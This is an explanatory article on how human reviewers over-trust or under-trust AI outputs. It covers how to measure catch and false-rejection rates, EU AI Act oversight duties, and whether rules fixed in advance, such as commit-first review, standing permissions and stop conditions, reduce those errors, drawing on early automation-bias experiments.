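# Over-trust and under-trust in human review of AI decisions, and whether rules fixed in advance reduce them

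## What reviewers of AI decisions do, how they err, and what a pre-committed rule is

In human review of AI decisions, a reviewer checks what an AI system recommends, produces or is about to do, and can accept, change, reject or stop it. Hospitals, public offices, employers and software companies use such review as a safeguard, and some laws require it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats the wider activity, human oversight, as deliberate work that an organisation has to assign to people, who need training and real means to intervene. Even then, reviewers let some wrong outputs through and reject some right ones. One proposed remedy is a rule that someone fixes before the case arrives, so that the reviewer has less to decide on the spot.

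Review takes different forms. A radiologist checks a head CT scan for bleeding after an AI tool has highlighted suspect regions and given a probability of haemorrhage. A licensing official opens a permit application that a program has already given a risk score, and can grant it, refuse it or ask for more documents. A programmer has told an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) to repair some software. The agent stops to ask permission to run a command that deletes a folder, and the programmer clicks to approve or deny it.

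The radiologist has the scan and the training to read it without help. The official has a file, but will probably never learn whether a refused applicant would have caused trouble. The programmer may face dozens of such requests in an afternoon and may not fully understand the command on the screen.

### The two errors and how to count them

All these decisions fit into one table.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects or corrects |
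|---|---|---|
| **AI output is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-trust |
| **AI output is wrong** | Over-trust | Correct rejection |

Over-trust is accepting an AI output that is wrong, and under-trust is rejecting or discounting one that is right. Much of the literature calls these "over-reliance" and "under-reliance", and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure them, defines them the same way. Under-trust can do as much damage as over-trust. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, leading to preventable deaths.

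Each row of the table gives a rate. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects. The false-rejection rate is the share of right AI outputs that the reviewer rejects. Both are needed to judge a reviewer, because someone who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate and someone who accepts everything has a false-rejection rate of zero. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes some studies that report the two separately, some that combine them into a sum or a ratio, and some that report neither and instead compare the accuracy of the person and AI together with that of the person alone. A combined figure can stay the same when one type of error falls and the other rises.

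The share of outputs that reviewers approve is the easiest number for organisations to collect and the least informative. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, 97 harmless and 3 harmful, and three programmers each handle all 100.

| Programmer | Harmless requests approved | Harmful requests approved | Approval rate | Catch rate | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 97 | 0 | 97% | 100% | 0% |
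| Blind | 94 | 3 | 97% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Approves everything | 97 | 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The perfect programmer and the blind one leave identical approval rates behind them. In general, if *w* is the share of wrong outputs, *k* the catch rate and *f* the false-rejection rate, then

approval rate = (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*) + *w*(1 − *k*).

With *w* at 3%, catching every harmful request instead of none lowers the approval rate by only three points, and a few needless refusals can hide that difference. Overall accuracy is no better a guide, because the programmer who approves everything is right 97 times in 100. The meaning of an approval rate also depends on *w*, which is often unknown outside an experiment. If 10 of the 100 requests had been harmful, 97 approvals would mean that at least 7 harmful ones were approved.

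A higher catch rate can also mislead. Reviewers may have become better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or they may simply have become more suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these two changes. It measures discrimination by a quantity called d′:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-rejection rate),

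where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, in standard deviations. A second quantity, the criterion, measures how readily the reviewer rejects. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study whose overseers are language models and not people, uses this approach and mentions a catch rate of 99% beside a false-rejection rate of 58%. Those two figures give a d′ of about 2.1. An overseer with the same d′ and no lean towards rejection would catch about 86% of the errors and wrongly reject about 14% of the correct recommendations. The 99% thus owes a good deal to suspicion. Applied to the 100 requests above, the suspicious overseer would refuse some 56 harmless requests in order to stop 3 harmful ones, which may be worth it if the harm is a deleted hospital database and is plainly not worth it if the harm is a misplaced file.

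These studies define "hit" and "false alarm" differently, so readers need to check the definitions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a hit means rejecting an error, and a false alarm means rejecting a correct recommendation. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit means accepting correct advice, and a false alarm means accepting incorrect advice. A high false-alarm rate therefore indicates under-trust in the first study and over-trust in the second.

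*Beyond AI advice* also counts only the cases in which the person's own decision had differed from the AI's, because people can agree with the AI without relying on it. For example, a radiologist may have seen a bleed before the tool marked it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore reports both the fraction of all cases in which people end up agreeing with the AI and the fraction of initial disagreements in which they switch to its answer. To measure the second, the experimenter must get each participant's answer before showing the AI's advice. This makes the measurement cleaner but changes the task, because asking reviewers for their own answer first is one of the remedies under study. Such an experiment cannot show how people review when they aren't asked to answer first.

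Gaube and colleagues set out three standards of effective oversight, each more demanding than the last. "Handover" requires the person to take control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. "Error detection" requires the person to spot bad outputs and decide whether to override them (an override is any decision that differs from the AI's recommendation). "Synergy" requires the person to correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, well enough that the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. Error detection can be judged by the catch rate alone, but judging synergy also requires the false-rejection rate.

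### The biases behind the errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of error, which psychologists first documented in aviation and monitoring tasks that used automation but no AI. A commission error is acting on the aid's wrong advice, as when a radiologist reports a bleed because the tool has marked a harmless shadow. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, the tool marks nothing, and the radiologist overlooks a real bleed. Both count as over-trust in the table above if we treat no mark as an output meaning that nothing is wrong. The distinction is still useful because a wrong mark gives the radiologist something specific to examine and question.

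Several other tendencies contribute to these mistakes. Anchoring occurs when the first figure or suggestion a person sees influences a later judgement, as when the official reads a risk score of 80 and then adjusts from 80 instead of starting with the file. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Vigilance declines over a long watch in which little happens, so attention is low when a rare fault appears. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many requests for approval. Here the person is busy throughout, but clicking has become routine. Escalation of commitment means continuing a course because one has already invested in it. A programmer who has let an agent work for six hours may approve a doubtful command because refusing would waste that time.

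Algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human judgement to an algorithm that performs as well or better, leads mainly to under-trust. Anchoring and confirmation bias can also cause under-trust, since reviewers may cling to their own first opinion as easily as to the AI's. A remedy that reduces the AI's influence on reviewers may therefore increase the influence of their own first guess.

### Rules fixed in advance

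A pre-committed rule is a rule about how to review, or when to stop, that someone sets before seeing the case. The reviewer, an employer, a software company or a legislator may set it. There are four types of these rules, which apply at different points.

Commit-first review requires the reviewer to record a judgement before seeing the AI's. For example, a radiologist enters a finding before seeing the regions the AI has highlighted. The procedure is meant to keep the reviewer from anchoring on the AI's judgement, and it also records what the reviewer thought unaided.

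Fixed review procedures set out the steps of the check. An official might have to compare the applicant's stated income with a tax document in every file, whatever the score, or pass each refusal to a colleague for a second reading. These rules are meant to prevent the shortcuts people take when an output looks plausible.

With standing permissions, the user sets rules in advance for whole classes of AI actions. A programmer can allow the agent to read any file in the project, forbid it to delete anything, and require it to ask before connecting to the internet. The agent then sends fewer requests, which should leave the user more attention for those that remain. However, a mistake in a rule affects every case the rule covers, without anyone reviewing them.

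A stop condition is a threshold, fixed in advance, at which an activity must halt. For example, an agent may have to stop after five failed attempts or after spending a set sum. The main purpose is to prevent escalation of commitment, the tendency to continue a failing activity because one has already invested in it. The threshold is set before anyone has made that investment.

Any of these rules can be binding or waivable, even with the same wording. The system enforces a binding rule, while the reviewer can set aside a waivable one when a case arrives. For example, commit-first review is binding if software hides the AI's marks until the radiologist has typed a finding, but waivable if a department guideline only asks radiologists to look at the scan first.

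Much of the evidence has to be interpreted differently depending on whether the rule was waivable or enforced. When a waivable rule fails to raise the catch rate in a trial, the reviewers may have ignored it or followed it to no effect, and nobody can tell which without a record of compliance. Enforcement removes most of that doubt, but only for behaviour that software can observe. For example, software can require the radiologist to type something before the marks appear, but the radiologist may still do so without looking hard at the scan.

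A binding rule applies even in cases its author did not foresee, including those where an experienced reviewer would have been right to depart from it. A rule that the reviewer can waive allows good exceptions, but reviewers grant them when fatigue and effort already spent most influence their judgment.

### Why law and policy take an interest

Automation bias persists with new AI tools, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. In one randomised experiment it cites, 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when correcting took extra effort, and also when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. The report adds that the size and persistence of the bias seem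 to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so no single figure applies to every workplace.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" AI systems. Paragraph 4(b) requires providers to supply these systems in a way that lets overseers remain aware that they may come to rely on the output automatically or too heavily, a tendency the Act calls automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is the only psychological bias the Act names. Article 14 has no equivalent provision on under-trust.

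The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed the duty because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

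Recruitment is an Annex III use. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that score and rank applicants and leave the final decision to a recruiter, who would be an overseer in the Act's sense. The licensing official may not be an overseer in that sense, because the Omnibus mentions risk-scoring tools for public permits as an example of AI systems that are not high-risk.

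Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the duty will achieve much as it stands. It falls on the provider, but the bias occurs among the staff of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Psychological research traces the bias partly to motivation and working conditions, which the provider does not control. The duty is also hard to enforce, because to prove that a reviewer over-relied on an output, an authority would need to know what the unbiased decision should have been, and this is unknown for many decisions.

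Most of Article 14 protects judgement in the moment. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation", and to halt the system with a stop button or a similar control. Unlike a stop condition, a stop button leaves the person to decide when to halt the system. Paragraph 5 comes closer to a pre-committed rule. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, and forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Overseers cannot waive this check, but it does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

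## When a fixed rule should do better than case-by-case judgement

Laws that require human review rest on the assumption that a person who checks an AI's output will leave fewer errors than the AI alone. This is true only if the reviewer catches more errors than they add. The same comparison can be used to test any rule about how to review.

### When review lowers the number of errors

Take a decision with two possible answers, such as granting or refusing a permit. The AI is wrong in a share *p* of cases. The reviewer has a catch rate *c* and a false-rejection rate *f*, and both kinds of mistake cost the same. Rejecting a wrong output then always gives the right answer, and rejecting a right output always gives a wrong one. The AI alone has an error rate of *p*. After review the error rate is

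*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

The first term covers the wrong outputs that the reviewer lets through, and the second covers the right outputs that the reviewer overturns. Review lowers the total only if

*p·c* > (1 − *p*)*·f*.

Suppose the licensing official reviews 1,000 applications, and the AI is wrong on 50 (5%). The official catches 20 of those errors (40%). Whether the review reduces errors overall depends on how many of the AI's 950 correct decisions the official wrongly overturns.

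| False-rejection rate | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors after review | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 9.5 | 39.5 | 68% |
| 2.1% | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50% |
| 3% | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 | 41% |

At a false-rejection rate of 1%, errors fall from 50 to 39.5. At 3% they rise to 58.5, so the office would make fewer errors without the official. Few organisations could detect a difference of two percentage points in this rate.

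The last column expresses the same condition as the share of overrides that are right. In a yes-or-no decision, every rejection is an override, so this share is *p·c* divided by *p·c* + (1 − *p*)*·f*. Review lowers the total exactly when the share is above one half. To apply this test, researchers need to know how the overridden cases turned out but not how many errors the reviewer missed, so it is useful for studying the records of judges and managers who overrule algorithms.

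As the AI improves, an official must be more accurate to reduce total errors, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to wrongly reject. An official who catches 40% of errors and wrongly rejects 3% of correct outputs reduces total errors only if the AI is wrong in more than about 7% of cases. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the same official would catch 4 errors in 1,000 files and add almost 30.

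Such an official might still be useful by rejecting less often. Under the bell-curve assumptions of signal detection theory, the rates of 40% and 3% correspond to a d′ (the measure of how well a reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones) of about 1.6. If an official with that d′ rejected only the most glaring errors, the catch rate would drop to about 16% and the false-rejection rate to about 0.4%. With the AI wrong in 5% of cases, total errors would then fall from 50 to about 46. A rule that allows overrides only on strong evidence could therefore make harmful review slightly helpful, even if officials got no better at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

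Most real decisions have unequal costs. If accepting a wrong output costs *A* and rejecting a right one costs *B*, review lowers the total cost only if

*p·c·A* > (1 − *p*)*·f·B*,

and the share of overrides that are right must exceed *B*/(*A* + *B*). In the example with a false-rejection rate of 3%, review pays once a wrong acceptance costs more than 1.4 times as much as a wrong rejection. If it costs ten times as much, slightly more than one right override in eleven is enough. But a high cost ratio does not excuse every level of suspicion. An overseer who refuses some 56 harmless requests to stop 3 harmful ones is worth having only if a harmful action costs at least 19 times as much as a needless refusal.

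Two other factors make the condition stricter. The first is that review takes time. At two minutes a file, the official who reduces 50 errors to 39.5 spends about three hours for each error avoided. The second is that when a decision has more than two possible answers, a reviewer can spot a wrong output and replace it with another wrong one. If only half of the errors caught are replaced with the right answer, and all errors are equally harmful, review breaks even only when two-thirds of overrides are of wrong outputs.

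### Why reviewers err

The catch rate and the false-rejection rate depend on working conditions as well as on the reviewer. Researchers have offered several explanations for poor review, which lead to different expectations about what a rule could do.

One explanation is limited attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, the poor monitoring of automated systems. They found that complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and automation bias, which can also affect teams, persists despite training and instructions.

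If they are right, a rule that only tells reviewers to be careful should achieve nothing. A useful rule would change what reviewers look at, for example by having the software open the applicant's tax document before it displays the risk score. It could also relieve reviewers of competing tasks. A longer checklist could make things worse by giving a busy person one more task. The finding about teams also matters for second readings, because two people who both see the AI's answer first may make the same mistake.

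Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) give another account of over-trust in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that it is a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a correct answer, often without noticing. They tested this in five online studies with 731 participants. Each participant had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested an answer. The AI's accuracy was usually set at exactly 80%. Some participants also saw an explanation in the form of the AI's supposed path through the maze, which crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

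Over-trust rose when the mazes became harder to solve. Highlighting the AI's path made no clear difference in small or medium mazes but reduced over-trust in large ones, where tracing a highlighted line takes much less work than finding the exit. The researchers had expected an effect in medium mazes too. When they gave the path as a list of words ("left, up, right"), over-trust was higher than with the highlighted path and no different from giving no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

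The same participants earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and they over-trusted the AI less when the pay was higher. If an AI is wrong one time in five, a perfect check adds at most 0.2 cents per maze to expected earnings at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher rate. In the last study, participants gave up more pay to see the highlighted path when the mazes were harder, and they gave up more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

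These results fit the idea that people respond to how much effort checking takes, but the five studies are not all independent, because two of them reused participants from the first. The participants were crowdworkers with little at stake. A path through a wall is also unusually easy to spot, and an AI's explanation of a diagnosis or a credit score seldom contains such an obvious flaw.

On this account, commit-first review should raise the catch rate because a reviewer who has already done the work saves no effort by copying the AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for "cognitive forcing functions", which are designs that make people think before they rely on the AI, for instance by imposing a wait. They suggest that these designs make relying on the AI take more time or effort. Rules that make checking easier should help too. The account also predicts that reviewers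 will skip a laborious rule they are allowed to waive whenever the expected gain looks small, and that this will happen more often as AI improves. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, perfectly checking a maze worth 50 cents gains half a cent on average. The catch rate may therefore fall just when the false-rejection rate must be lower to satisfy the inequality.

A third account is that each request for review uses up some of a person's attention, so sending more requests makes each review worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, credits this idea to earlier work on fatigue and applies it to AI agents. Turan considers a program that gives each of an agent's actions a risk score, allows the low-scoring ones and sends the rest to a person.

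In Turan's simulation, the reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a capacity of *C* requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability reaches that minimum at the 65th request. Turan ran the simulation on 125 agent actions, most of them chosen to be difficult, and labelled 83 as needing approval or a block.

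| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The simulation involved no human participants, and its result follows from the fatigue curve that Turan assumed, as the paper acknowledges. A reviewer whose reliability never fell would do best by reviewing every action. The table also counts only dangerous actions that get through, not harmless ones that a tired reviewer might refuse. The simulation is useful for showing precisely what fatigue would imply if it followed this curve.

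If reviewers do tire in this way, standing permissions should help them catch a larger share of the errors in the requests they still review. The permissions do more harm than good once they are so broad that the errors nobody reviews outweigh this gain. Commit-first review and long procedures look less attractive here because they add work to every case. A radiologist who must type a finding before seeing the AI's marks may read the first twenty scans more accurately, but then tire and read the last twenty less accurately.

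### The case for deciding early

Someone who writes a rule before seeing the AI's output cannot anchor on it. For example, an official might decide in advance to refer every application with undeclared income to a colleague. If the official instead judged each application after seeing its risk score, a low score such as 12 might make undeclared income look like a clerical slip.

Rules also remove inconsistency. If an official grants one of two identical applications and refuses the other, at least one decision is wrong. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed roughly 20 studies that compared formulas with clinicians' judgement. In nearly all of them, the formula predicted at least as well as the clinicians, although the clinicians had additional information in several of the studies. Psychologists later built formulas from clinicians' own past judgements and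 found that these often predicted better than the clinicians. Such a formula contains no knowledge that the clinician lacks, and its main advantage is that it always gives the same answer to the same facts.

Luchins (2012), in *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge*, objects that these comparisons examined isolated decisions in the laboratory rather than in clinical practice, and that attempts to use the formulas in practice have generally failed. Meehl's results are also hard to apply to the review of AI, because his formulas replaced the clinician's judgement, and in human review the AI already fills the formula's role. Taken at face value, his evidence is a reason to override the AI less often. It supports standing permissions and stop conditions more directly than commit-first review, because they settle a question by a fixed criterion, while commit-first review leaves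 the judgement to the person and may preserve all the inconsistency of human judgement.

Consistency also requires somebody to choose a standard. When Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers, the "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 safe and the "cautious" one only 45. People who review agents may well differ in the same way. A rule can set one level of acceptable risk for the whole office, but that level may still be wrong.

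Self-binding offers another reason to fix a rule in advance, one that concerns motives more than accuracy. The economist Thomas Schelling described people who restrict their own future choices because they expect to want something different later, such as a sleeper who puts the alarm clock on the far side of the room. A programmer is in a similar position in the morning if she knows that by late afternoon she will approve almost anything to get the task finished. Refusing a request inconveniences her immediately, while the harm from approving a bad one, such as a deleted database, may come later and fall on someone else. If she sets the rule in the morning, she can weigh the harm against the inconvenience before she faces it.

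People do not always choose their own limits well. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported in 2002 that many students set themselves coursework deadlines earlier than they had to, with penalties for lateness. In their proofreading experiment, self-chosen deadlines led to better work than a single final deadline, but evenly spaced deadlines set by the experimenters worked best. By analogy, reviewers who write their own rules may make them too lenient, and an employer or software company might write better ones. However, the experiments dealt with procrastination, which is a different problem from approving decisions too quickly.

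### The broken leg

Meehl also described the best-known objection to fixed rules. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will probably go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The formula does not allow for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data.

Reviewers of AI may also know something that a fixed rule doesn't take into account. The official may know that a flood destroyed the applicant's tax records. The programmer may know that the folder an agent wants to delete holds the only copy of a client's data, even though a standing permission covers folders of that kind. Binding rules would require the official to refuse the application and the programmer to let the agent delete the folder.

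Whether reviewers should be free to make exceptions to a rule depends, as with overriding the AI, on whether they would correct more errors than they add. Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer in 20 of 1,000 cases. A well-informed reviewer recognises 15 of these and departs from the rule, but also wrongly departs from it in 3% of the other 980 cases, which is about 29. Five of the rule's errors remain and the reviewer adds 29, so the total rises from 20 to 34.

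Dawes, Faust and Meehl wrote in a 1989 article that clinicians who may depart from the formula "identify too many 'exceptions'", as quoted on the website CogSci Summaries. According to the same summary, a clinician can beat the formula by detecting a rare fact, and clinical judgement may be preferable where mistakes have serious consequences. A cast on a leg is an unusually good reason for an exception because anyone can verify it and it almost certainly affects the evening's plans. A feeling that an applicant seems honest is harder to verify, and its bearing on the outcome is less certain.

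A fixed rule should also lose less to case-by-case judgement when cases are similar. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) developed a method for choosing which aspects of a case a person should assess after an AI has assessed them all. They applied it to papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, with ten aspects such as originality and clarity. The method chose the same three aspects for every paper, and human assessments of those three, combined with the AI's assessments, predicted the reviewers' average score almost as well as human assessments of all ten. In a simulation where cases fell into distinct types, choosing aspects case by case did better. The human assessments came from a language model's reading of existing reviews, so the study is evidence about which assessments are useful, but not about how reviewers behave under such a rule.

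If reviewers can waive a rule, it can turn back into case-by-case judgement, because they decide on the spot whether a case is an exception. A programmer who would have approved a dangerous command at five o'clock can just as easily decide that the rule against it does not apply that day.

The people who write the rule can make exceptions harder without forbidding them by listing acceptable grounds in advance, requiring evidence that another person could check, or having a colleague approve each waiver. If reviewers respond to effort, as the maze studies suggest, requiring even a short written justification should discourage weak exceptions. It will discourage some good ones too, and an organisation can learn which kind it has discouraged only from the outcomes of the waived cases.

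### Predictions for the trials

The explanations of poor review lead to different predictions for the rules that govern individual checks.

| Rule | If attention is limited | If people weigh the cost of checking | If each request tires the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit-first review | Helps if the reviewer really examines the evidence first | Helps, because copying the AI saves less work | Helps early in a session and may do harm later |
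| Fixed review procedures | Help if they put evidence in view; reminders have no effect | Help if they make checking easier; reviewers skip laborious waivable steps | Longer procedures lower the catch rate sooner |
| Standing permissions | Help by removing competing tasks | Help if the remaining requests are more often wrong and so more worth checking | Help until unreviewed errors outweigh the gain |

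Several rows contain the same prediction for different reasons, so an overall improvement may not show why a rule worked. The order of cases can help separate the explanations. If requests tire the reviewer, the catch rate should fall as a session goes on, even when pay and the AI's error rate stay the same. If reviewers mainly weigh the reward for checking against the effort, the catch rate should rise with the reward and fall when checking takes more effort, at any point in the session.

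If fixed rules help through self-binding, then when reviewers are tired or have already invested effort in the task, those who cannot waive a rule should do better than those who can waive the same rule. The difference should be clearest for stop conditions. A waivable rule should do better where reviewers often have reliable information that the rule leaves out. A fair comparison has to include some of these "broken leg" cases, since a trial without any would favour the binding rule. Another option is to remove the reviewer from some cases altogether, which Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky examined in a fact-checking experiment.

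A rule can also raise the catch rate and the false-rejection rate together. If the first rises by Δ*c* and the second by Δ*f*, the total number of errors falls only if

*p·*Δ*c* > (1 − *p*)*·*Δ*f*.

When an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, a rule reduces total errors only if it raises the catch rate by more than 19 percentage points for each point it adds to the false-rejection rate. In an experiment where half of the AI's outputs are wrong, the catch rate only has to rise by more than one point. Suppose a rule raises the catch rate from 40% to 60% and the false-rejection rate from 1% to 3%. Over 1,000 decisions, it would prevent a net 90 errors in that experiment, but add a net 9 in a workplace where the AI is wrong 5% of the time. A rule can therefore reduce errors in an experiment and increase them in the workplace, even if reviewers have the same catch and false-rejection rates in both.

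## The simulator and laboratory experiments that first documented the biases

Researchers studied how people supervise machines long before today's AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers who automate an industrial process leave the operator to do the tasks they could not automate and to watch for faults. The paper cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators who only watch also lose the practice they need to take over when something fails. And if a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no good way to judge its decisions.

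Bainbridge also explained why rules might not solve the problem. Requiring operators to keep a log is a classic way to make them check the instruments, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Written procedures cannot cover every fault, so a company that trains operators to follow instructions still depends on their intelligence to handle the rest. Where stopping a process is simple and cheap, she recommended automatic shutdown, which amounts to a binding stop condition.

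Some of Bainbridge's examples concern under-trust. At one automated plant, operators switched the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present. She also cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Commit-first review could add work and worsen performance in the same way. Bainbridge argued from examples, however, and experiments did not measure how badly people monitor automation until a decade later.

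### Missing what the aid misses

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions and missed some. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

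After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at noticing what the automated routine had missed if its reliability was constant than if it varied. Some of the people with constant reliability had a routine that was poor throughout, so people may relax when an aid is predictable, even if it isn't reliable. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very well whether reliability varied or not, as one would expect if the earlier misses came from other tasks competing for their attention.

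In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka compared 80 students, half with an aid and half without, on a simplified flying task that lasted a little over an hour. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a point on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. The aid announced these events and told the students what to do. Of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

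| Events | Number | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gives a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Some of these figures are derived by subtraction from the averages Skitka reports. Students without an aid had no wrong instructions to follow, and the totals imply that they got credit for all six events in which the aid's instruction was wrong.

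Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 97% for students without it. (Skitka's discussion gives 65% for the aided group, but an average of 2.44 misses in six events implies 59%.) Aided students resisted only about a third of the aid's wrong instructions, although the gauge or map that contradicted it was on the same screen. Almost a quarter of them followed all six. They caught about 47% of the aid's failures, counting missed alerts and wrong instructions together.

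Even so, the students with the aid got five more events right out of 100 than those without it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, report that people without an aid outperformed those with one. This matches the table's rows for events where the aid failed, but not the total. The aid raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by just over 50 when it failed. If the students had kept behaving the same way, the benefit would have disappeared once the aid failed on about one event in five.

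The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. They estimated that it announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, and their estimate of how often its instructions were correct was too low by a similar margin. Those who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. The students answered these questions after the session, though, so their reliance on the aid may have shaped their answers.

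Experienced professionals showed the same problem. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested airline pilots who flew highly automated aircraft in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. In one scenario, all the pilots who received a false engine-fire warning shut the engine down, though they later said in interviews that they would not do so on such a warning alone. Pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared, so an investigator who relied on a reviewer's own account might wrongly conclude that the reviewer had checked.

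### What the early remedies achieved

In a further experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and told a second group that they had to. They told a third group that they had to check and also explained omission and commission errors to them. Half the participants in each group saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

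| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can verify | 3.84 |
| You must verify | 3.31 |
| You must verify, with an explanation of the errors | 2.59 |

Only the explanation produced a statistically clear reduction, and students who received it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. None of the remedies reduced omission errors. A warning may help less with these errors because nothing prompts the user to check when the aid is silent.

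The instruction to verify was an early version of a waivable rule. The experiment had no record of whether participants followed it, because the gauges were always on the screen and the software could not detect whether anyone looked at them.

Working in pairs made no detectable difference to either error. However, the second student had 75 multiplication problems to solve while helping to monitor the flight, and both students saw the aid's announcements. The experiment therefore tested a busy colleague with the same information, which is a weaker safeguard than an independent second reader. The sample of 48 pairs and 48 people working alone may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

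Holding people accountable had mixed results. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Among the airline pilots, imposed accountability had no significant effect. Mosier and colleagues found afterwards that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. Careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable, so this comparison does not show that employers could make pilots more careful by holding them accountable.

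Seeing an aid fail seems to reduce over-trust more than being warned that it can fail. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people control a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some participants had seen the aid fail during training, while the others had only heard that it could. The first group checked more of the relevant information before acting on a diagnosis, but were still at some risk of following a false one. Bainbridge had warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it, so exposure to failures may also raise the false-rejection rate.

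### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, studied people searching images for particular objects without any aid. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people in that study missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites later work that found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets are even rarer in cancer screening and baggage checks, at well below 1%.

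If the AI is good, its wrong outputs are also rare targets. The last section's calculations held the catch rate constant as the AI's error rate fell, but this effect suggests that the catch rate would fall too, making review even less likely to reduce total errors. The size of the drop may be different, though, because finding a flaw in an argument is a different task from finding a knife in an X-ray image.

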